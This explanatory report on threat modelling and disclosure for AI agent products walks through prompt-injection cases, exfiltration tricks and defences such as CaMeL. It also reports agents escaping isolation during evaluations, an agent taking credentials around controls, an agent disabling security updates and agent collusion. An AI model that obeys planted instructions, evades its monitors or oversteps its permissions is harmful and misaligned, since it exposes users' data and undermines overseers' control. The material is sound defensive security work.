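# Threat modelling and security disclosure for autonomous AI agent products

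## What an agent product is, and what threat modelling and disclosure mean

An AI agent product is a released product in which an AI model plans steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent inside it, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs commands on a user's computer. These products are worth attacking because people give them access to their inboxes, files and logged-in accounts. No developer can stop every attack, so each has to decide which ones its product must withstand and what to tell other people about the rest. Engineers call the first task "threat modelling". The second is called "disclosure", a term that covers at least three different activities.

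### How an agent works

Programmers argued for years over what "agent" should mean. After collecting 211 definitions on Twitter, the software developer Simon Willison settled on a short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text.

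A program called the scaffolding or harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the text the model returns contains a tool request, such as one to open the inbox, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent by the same loop in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

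The harness, rather than the model, accesses the mailbox, using permissions that the user granted. A developer can put a check between the model's request and the action, and many protections sit at that point. To an outside observer, though, the action may look like that of an authorised person. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an attacker who takes over a trusted purchasing agent and approves payments. In that example, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

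A chatbot's output usually does harm only if a person runs the bad code or believes the bad advice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can do the damage directly. The index covers 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue goals that take several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and having write access to a computer. ChatGPT and Claude both qualified, so the same app can be a chatbot for one request and an agent for the next.

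A conventional mail program forwards a message because the user pressed a button or set up a rule, and a programmer wrote the code that connects the two. In an agent, the model picks the next step from whatever text is in the prompt, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions faulty log-in mechanisms and memory errors as problems that agents share with other programs. NIST also asks about risks that come from the model: hostile data, in training or in use; backdoors planted in the model; and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The Australian guidance gives an example of the last kind, in which an agent with the goal of keeping a system running switches off security updates because they need a restart.

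Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*).

### Prompt injection

The most discussed attack on agents is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, perhaps to get it to break its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, without using the product. NIST notes that the user is the victim in many indirect attacks. It attributes the weakness to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and it found no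 defence that fully removes it.

The meaning of "prompt injection" varies, which matters when comparing companies' documents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a help page for the public, uses the term only for attacks by a third party, which excludes attempts by users to trick the model.

An injected instruction does no harm unless the agent can do something harmful with it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security work to explain this. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For example, email from strangers is a source, and the ability to send email is a sink. A product with both needs some protection between them, and OpenAI advises designing that protection on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed.

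### Threat models

A threat model records what a system protects, from whom and how, and which attacks it does not try to stop. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, the veteran security engineers Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) call it the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis. Their definition includes documents that go by other names, such as security guides for operators. It even includes the rules of programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, because those rules state which threats the company considers its responsibility. Kohnfelder and Shostack also want a threat model to state what the designers did not try to prevent, such as attacks by a dishonest administrator.

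A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted destination and must be checked. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer's protections are in place, and someone has to accept it.

Methods for building a threat model range from elaborate diagrams to a conversation at a whiteboard. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) fits most of them under four questions and is particular about their wording. This section applies the questions to a hypothetical mail agent that reads a user's email, opens web pages and sends messages from the user's address. The user types, "Go through my unread mail, look up whatever you need and answer what you can."

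### The mail agent in four questions

**What are we working on?** Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen everything it has already finished. Teams usually answer this question with a sketch of how data moves. In the mail agent, the user's request, the developer's instructions, the unread messages and any web pages all flow into one prompt, and requests for tools flow out.

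The assets are the contents of the mailbox, the accounts the browser is logged in to, and the user's reputation, since the agent writes as the user. Access to the mailbox can also give access to the user's other accounts, because other services send password-reset links there.

The sketch also shows the trust boundaries. Email and web text cross one when they enter the prompt, and the model's requests cross another on their way to the tools. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent risks and controls, marks a less obvious boundary where the application displays the agent's output. If the app loads an image from an address the agent wrote, private data can leak as part of that address.

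**What can go wrong?** Shostack worded this question plainly so that people wouldn't argue about what counts as a "threat". Possible attackers include anyone who knows the user's email address, can edit a page the agent might open, or has taken over a friend's account. They can reach the agent through messages, attachments and web pages.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes two attacks that closely fit the mail agent. In the first, which is hypothetical, the agent is summarising the user's inbox when it reads a malicious email telling it to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on its own browser agent found the second during testing. The user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the chief executive a resignation letter on the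 user's behalf instead.

Other attacks require even less knowledge of the victim. NIST describes an email containing instructions for the agent to send similar emails to everyone in the address book, which turns the message into a worm. Some failures happen without an attacker, as in Google's example of an agent that writes to the wrong "Mike".

**What are we going to do about it?** A team can mitigate, eliminate, transfer or accept a risk. The question is deliberately broader than "How will we fix it?" to allow for all of these options.

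The developer could eliminate the worst risks in the mail agent by letting it draft messages but never send them. The product would then no longer do what people bought it for, so most of the work is mitigation. The developer can add an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The developer can also run the browser in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and programs the agent can reach, regardless of the model's output. Finally, the developer can cut permissions down to what the task needs. The Australian guidance gives write access to any inbox as an example of a permission that is far too broad for an email assistant.

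Transfer is harder to spot. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out where they can, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed" with their email. The advice is sensible, but it moves part of the job to the user. It reduces risk only as far as people follow it, and the mail agent's owner has already ignored it by making that sweeping request.

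A short version of the finished record might look like this:

| Threat | Developer's response | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the agent forward private documents | Approval prompt showing the recipient and attachments | The user approves without reading |
| A web page makes the agent put mailbox data into a link and open it | Check on outgoing web addresses | Data leaves in a form the check misses |
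| A message tells the agent to mail copies of itself to all contacts | Cap on recipients per task | The message spreads slowly |
| The agent writes to the wrong person | Full address in the approval prompt | The user overlooks the error |
| A thief uses the owner's unlocked laptop | None; out of scope | All of it |

**Did we do a good job?** Shostack means both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the effort. He suggests checking whether later tests, outside reports and incidents reveal fewer or milder problems. For the mail agent, the obvious step is to attack it before release and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. The conditions matter a good deal. OpenAI says that one attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing with a particular user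 request that told the agent to research the day's emails and check every source. A narrower request might have produced a different rate.

A year without a security incident after release would prove little. Kohnfelder and Shostack observe that severe flaws can go unnoticed for years because no attacker has looked for them.

The last column of the table connects threat modelling to disclosure. The developer decides to accept the residual risk, but a wrong decision harms the user's mailbox. Unless the developer discloses the decision, the user cannot know that anyone made it.

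### Three kinds of disclosure

Telling users about risks at release is the broadest kind of disclosure. It includes help pages, warnings inside the product and system cards, which are developers' published reports on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. For the mail agent, the developer would explain that hidden instructions in an email can misdirect the agent, and that the approval prompt will not catch every case. This kind of disclosure describes a class of attack without identifying a particular flaw.

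Handling flaw reports from outsiders begins when someone finds a specific email that works. Security researchers usually mean this when they say "disclosure", and it has its own vocabulary:

- Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed period.
- A disclosure policy is a vendor's published set of rules on which flaw reports it accepts and how it handles them.
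- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.
- A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that gives a known software vulnerability a unique number. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.
- CVSS is a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a vulnerability.

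The scope of a bug bounty or disclosure policy can reveal more of the threat model than the marketing does. If the mail agent's policy excluded every report that depends on the user clicking "approve", the company would be treating careless approval as the user's risk.

In incident reporting, a company tells the affected customers, a regulator or the public about something that has happened, such as someone's tax documents going to a stranger. This differs from reporting a flaw, which may not have harmed anyone. There may also be no flaw to patch after an incident, for example when a tired user approves the wrong message.

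Companies often present these activities side by side, but doing one kind of disclosure well is no evidence of doing the others well. OpenAI's help page, for example, lists its bug bounty next to its safety tips for users. Both are useful, but the owner of a mailbox does not learn from a bounty what could go wrong with that mailbox.

Evidence on how developers handle threat modelling and disclosure comes from arguments based on the design of agents, the documents developers publish, records of how people use the controls, attack tests, surveys, reports of particular cases, legal texts and the history of earlier software launches. The published documents are limited. The AI Agent Index found system cards specific to the agent for only 4 of its 30 products, so much of what is known about the other 26 has to come from people outside the companies.

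## Design arguments: why agents strain older threat models

A design argument infers the attacks a system allows from how the system works. It can show that a product is open to attack, or that a particular guarantee is possible, before any attack has happened, but it can't show how often attacks happen, because that depends on whether people attempt them. The main design arguments about agents start from how a language model receives text.

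### Instructions and data in one stream

Many websites build database commands out of text that visitors type. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of those commands, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

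Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can use parameterised queries to keep them separate. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve it, the model receives the recruiter's request and the hidden order as one sequence of tokens.

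Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for attacks. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They make attacks harder, but prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a language model's defences. Researchers spent years hardening image classifiers against malicious inputs, but attackers kept finding ways around the defences, and the same has happened with language models so far. The conjecture extrapolates from that record, which is changing. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code. Willison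 wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such protection could catch instructions for running a project's tests that tell the agent to fetch a malicious package first, since those look like ordinary documentation.

His example also shows why a perfect filter would not solve the problem. Agents often have to follow instructions they find while working. An agent setting up a program must follow the set-up guide, and the mail agent, whose owner told it to "answer what you can", must act on requests from other people. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming mail would also remove the requests the agent is supposed to answer.

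### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges the attacker lacks. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission could destroy the file by naming it as the compiler's output file.

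A stranger cannot open the mailbox but can write to the mail agent, which can open it. Checking the agent's login doesn't help, because the login is genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised.

Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage with safeguards that contain no model. One simple rule, which the post takes from an exchange between Willison and another developer, is that a model reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. The mail agent would lose access to the mailbox as soon as it opened a stranger's email. That is safe, but much of the product depends on breaking the rule. David C accepts that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad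 use of a language model.

Christodorescu and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every request against a policy before it is carried out, so the security argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

Writing the policy is the difficult part. An Android app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. The mail agent's job changes with every request its owner types, and so do the permissions it needs. Turning "answer what you can" into a list of permitted actions is an unsolved research problem. Even a small error in a policy can leak data. Earlier versions of Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. A planted instruction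 could make Claude Code put a secret into the address to ping, and looking up that address would send the secret to the attacker.

### The three-part danger

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a test for data theft risk that needs no policy language. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out.

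The mail agent has all three as soon as it is deployed: a private mailbox, email from strangers, and the ability to send messages and open web addresses. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them.

He recommends removing one of the three capabilities completely. He does not trust filters that catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The problem is worse for a product with many users. If an attacker sent one email to a million mail agents and 1% of them followed its instructions, the attacker would gain access to ten thousand mailboxes.

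The mail agent needs private data and untrusted content to do its job, so the remaining option is to restrict its ability to send data out. Willison finds this the easiest capability to restrict in most products, but it is easy to leave a gap. Anthropic allowed Claude's page-fetching tool to open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The tool was allowed to open every link, and the order of the visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

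Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers. Each supplier may have a sound threat model for its own tool, but none has examined the combination.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's test concerns theft. It doesn't cover the planted email that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter, since the attacker in that case took nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to include harmful actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

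- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the one here. Under [BC], the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. This blocks strangers but not an attacker who has taken over a trusted sender's account. Under [AC], it reads anything but has no access to sensitive data, which might suit a test environment but is useless for managing a real inbox. Under [AB], it reads the whole mailbox but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

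[AB] is the only realistic choice for the mail agent, and it has two variants. The first, a list of trusted recipients, keeps tax documents from a stranger but does little against a message that tells the agent to mail copies to every contact, because the contacts are the trusted recipients. The second, human checking, covers both cases as long as the human reads the drafts. Meta says a compliant design can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

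Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected to Meta's diagram marking the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. A Meta employee who helped write the rule replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without [B] may write and communicate freely only where nothing important can break, such as in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum.

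The reply answers the objection by relying more heavily on [B]. A developer then has to decide which systems count as sensitive, and the rule gives little help. For instance, a mail agent with an empty mailbox may look like an [AC] design, but it still writes from its owner's address, which is sensitive because an attacker could use it to forge a resignation letter.

Memory causes a further problem because the rule applies to one session at a time, and an instruction planted in one session can do damage in another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, uses a stricter version of the rule that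 counts long-term storage as a fourth capability and still allows only two.

### CaMeL: separation outside the model

The Rule of Two removes capabilities, whereas Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is designed to keep them and control how they combine. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing the agent between two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

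Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example from the DeepMind paper. The user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never sees the notes. From the request it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
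2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line requires understanding the notes, the interpreter hands them to a "quarantined" model. That model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Labels carry over, so an address that came out of untrusted notes is untrusted too.
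4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy might let the agent send email only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any others.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox. The privileged model never reads that line, and the program contains no step that forwards mailboxes, so the attack fails. A cleverer attacker changes Bob's address instead. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the wrong person. Willison's original two-model design did not defend against this attack, and the labels and policies are meant to catch it.

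*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first guarantee, "control-flow integrity", as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that only trusted information has shaped. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee holds however the attacker words the message.

The guarantee holds only if the request is trustworthy, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap in the design. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the privileged model reads it. The guarantee also depends on someone writing the policies and keeping them up to date, and users who get too many approval prompts start approving everything.

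The interpreter also has to track labels correctly, and Garby, Gordon and Sands found cases where CaMeL's does not (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). When a program sets a variable inside an "if" statement, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if that branch runs. If the branch doesn't run, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the result of the test, which may depend on a secret. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs outside the part that tracks labels. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated restarts can reveal all of it.

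Even a flawless interpreter could not stop an attacker who supplies false content for a task the user wants done. If the user says "pay the bill in this file" and the attacker has replaced the bill, an agent that pays it is doing what the user asked. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit on every defence based on tracking data.

### The cost in completed tasks

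*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and performed tasks about as well as an undefended agent. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Later groups that ran CaMeL themselves found a larger loss of task performance.

Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each on two models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs on one model and 71% on the other. With them on, it completed 37.5% on both. *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival defence, reports a similar completion rate for CaMeL across the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

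Both groups were presenting competing systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues, by contrast, were extending CaMeL, which one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped create. They tested it without policies on industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divides among four others. CaMeL still lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Fixing the plan in advance therefore lowers task completion even without policies to block actions, though the loss seems smaller with better models.

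Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can only handle cases its program already covers, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, the program sometimes continued without detecting the mismatch.

CaMeL suits requests that contain their own plan, such as "Send Bob the document", much better than it suits the mail agent's request. That request doesn't contain a plan because the emails describe the work, and the privileged model must not read them. The 2025 paper that Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this trade-off, and its patterns stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

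### Later work on the same idea

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the guarantee. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any of it runs. They turn it into a map of possible steps and test rules such as this one:

`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

`AG` means "at every step on every path", so under this rule the plan must never send money if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that broke it and the model tries again. The check is cautious about loops and may reject some safe plans.

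Garby and colleagues wrote a new language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it has a property called noninterference. For secrets, this means that if two runs differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer must see the same results with the same probabilities, apart from whether the program finishes. With enforcement on, their agent completed 75% of the banking runs on GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's share. Part of the gain comes from "endorsement", which lets the model mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive step while it is writing the plan, before it has seen any outside data. Endorsement recovers some legitimate tasks but weakens the protection. Across three models, the protection failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both when the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay.

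*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks in advance. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended ones. Policies are hard to write for these agents because "click at this point" could mean almost anything. Foerster and colleagues also showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent into a branch written for real notices, an attack they call "branch steering".

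Peters-Gill and colleagues studied what happens when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, a user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first agents treated as data and ignored. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a new plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

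The system as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent had kept its own. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels fixes this, because the receiving planner never reads the data. This change reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### What threat catalogues add

A team without time for formal proofs can start from a list of threats. The best-known list for ordinary software is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

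Two newer catalogues deal with agents. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning, failures that cascade from one agent to others, and "rogue agents". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO earlier that year. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace of agents around it. A team looks for threats in each layer and then for ways a problem in one layer could spread to another.

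Many agent threats fit STRIDE well. If a planted email makes the mail agent put private text into a web address and open it, that is information disclosure. The route is new, but a team that asked where private data could leak would have a fair chance of finding it.

The Australian guidance describes an agent that switches off security updates to avoid a restart. Older threat models fit this case badly because there is no attacker. The agent is using its own account and a permission its owner gave it, so nobody has spoofed an identity or gained a privilege. Google's risk map includes such cases under "rogue actions", a category that covers accidents as well as attacks.

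Sometimes the agent itself is the attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The individual steps of such a break-out fit STRIDE's categories, but a team would find them only if it had listed its own agent as a possible attacker.

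None of these catalogues gives likelihoods. The mail agent's developer can learn from an entry that poisoned memory is possible, but not whether to expect one attempt a year or a thousand a day. Expert rankings don't provide this information either. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance among all AI security work in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts. That ranking is a judgement about where effort would help. A developer choosing between a cap on recipients and a check on stored memories still has to find out which attack people are attempting.

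## What developers state about threats and limits when they release an agent

A developer that releases an agent usually publishes something about the attacks it planned for, such as a support page, a warning label, a post about the design, a system card or a security policy. These documents are good evidence of what the developer intended but not of how well the protections work. Microsoft, for instance, published a policy framework in December 2026 that calls for strict limits on what agents can reach. Zorz (2026), in *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*, reports that Microsoft included a failure of its own Azure SRE Agent, which got around controls to obtain credentials and stored them outside the intended process, both in testing and in operation.

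The documents also have different readers. Microsoft wrote its Windows support page for anyone with a PC, while Google wrote its risk map for engineers, so if one document omits a topic, the company may have covered it elsewhere. We can still compare the documents on who might attack, what the developer protects, where the trust boundary lies, what risk remains and who has to accept it.

### Who might attack, and how

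Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated on 5 December 2025, is a support page for a Windows preview in which agents click, type and scroll through a user's apps. It warns of "cross-prompt injection" (XPIA), Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, through documents or on-screen text, and mentions data theft and malware as consequences. It does not state who might carry out an attack or what access they would need. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) is just as brief and refers to the attacker as "a third party".

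Google's risk map gives more detail, especially about timing. An attacker can plant an instruction that stays inactive until an unrelated event triggers it. In Google's example, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. Other planted instructions wait for a set number of interactions, so the harmful action appears to have no cause. Google also warns of tools whose suppliers describe them falsely, and of attackers who hijack messages between two agents. A developer who checked only the email the mail agent was currently reading would miss all of these threats.

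*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), from Google's Chrome team, sets out a narrower threat model for the agent in its browser. It names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to such browsers and notes that the injected instructions can appear in a user review or in outside content embedded in a page. An attacker may therefore only need to post a review, rather than run a malicious website or break into a legitimate one. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) similarly counts every page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route for an attack on its browser agent.

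OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, has a much narrower policy. In the early 2026 version, the maintainers treat everyone who can log in to an installation as a trusted operator. They exclude reports about installations that the owner has exposed to the public internet or that are shared by people who don't trust one another. They also exclude prompt injection unless the attack gets past a separate control, such as a login check or a sandbox. Under that rule, if instructions in an email got the agent to forward tax documents using a tool its owner had given it, this would not count as a flaw in OpenClaw. The maintainers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, so they don't treat it as a security boundary.

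In its documentation for Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, Microsoft warns of agents that multiply as staff create their own, have too much access, lack proper authentication, or are manipulated into abusing their tools. The first three problems don't require anyone to fool a model and can begin with an employee who sets up an agent carelessly.

### What the developer protects, and where the boundary lies

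On Windows, Microsoft separates agents from users by giving each agent its own account, and its principles bar an agent from holding more permissions than the user who started it. Microsoft also states a goal that users approve all requests for their data and all actions. However, an agent can request read and write access to six folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep the files they most want to protect. If the user chooses "Allow Always", the agent can open those folders whenever it needs them. Microsoft evidently counts this standing permission as approval, although someone who read only the goal might expect the agent to ask each time.

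OpenAI's warnings focus on network access. *Elevated Risk labels*, an undated OpenAI help page, explains the orange warning that the company attaches to certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where a developer can let the agent go online, for example to look up documentation. OpenAI's design post describes network access as both a source of attacks and a sink for stolen data.

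Chrome limits what its agent can do based on the user's task. One component decides which websites are relevant to the request, and whether the agent may act on each one or only read it. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model sees a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. The Chrome team took the idea partly from the dual-model pattern and from CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the checker is a language model and can misjudge an action, so the design makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule one out. Chrome also asks the user before the agent completes a payment or sends a message.

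Google's risk map recommends stricter controls than the developers of any of these products promise. It recommends requiring the user's approval for every action that changes the user's data or acts on the user's behalf. It also recommends treating the minimum set of permissions as an upper limit and narrowing access further to fit each request. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table should not share the user's health history, even if it can read it. Applying this to the mail agent would require turning "answer what you can" into a list of permissions, which is an unsolved problem.

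### Harm from an outsider and harm from the agent itself

The documents discussed so far all deal in some way with an outsider hijacking the agent, but they differ in how they treat harm the agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong files because it misjudged its task. A filter that catches planted instructions does not prevent this second kind of harm.

| Document | An outsider hijacks the agent | The agent does harm with no attacker |
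|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Windows page (December 2025) | Covered | Mentioned as a functional limitation |
| Microsoft's insider guidance (October 2026) | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels (2026) | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Google's risk map (undated) | Covered, as "malicious rogue actions" | Covered, as "accidental rogue actions" |
| Google's Chrome design (December 2025) | Covered, as the main threat | Covered indirectly, by checking actions against the user's goal |
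| Anthropic's system cards (2026) | Covered | Covered |
| OpenClaw's security policy (early 2026) | Excluded unless another control fails | No separate category |

On the Windows page, Microsoft listed hallucinations and "unexpected outputs" as limits on what the models could do, separately from the security risks. By October 2026, less than a year later, it was treating a model's own behavior as a security problem.

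In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes that companies handle models as they handle powerful employees. He observes that programmers could trace what older software did to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or settings in the same way. He sets aside the problem of making models well behaved and wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." Powerful employees can cause trouble without being malicious, because they can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, so a company gives them identities, limits their privileges and logs their activity.

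Nine days later, Hayete Gallot, executive vice president of Microsoft Security, said more bluntly that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever made them, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. She also wrote that agents will collude with other agents to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised", so her threat model is not limited to prompt injection.

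*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes the products Microsoft announced with this guidance. Each agent has a risk score that rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent might first be limited to read-only access. The system can then require a person's approval for more serious actions, and at the highest scores it isolates the agent or shuts it down. Permissions last only as long as the task. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent can't switch it off.

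This approach lets a security team revoke an agent's access without first establishing whether the agent is hijacked, confused or pursuing its goal by a forbidden route. However, the word "intended" is hard to apply when an agent's instructions are broad. A payroll agent that starts reading source code has clearly drifted, but the mail agent's owner asked it to look up whatever it needed, and almost any behaviour fits that request.

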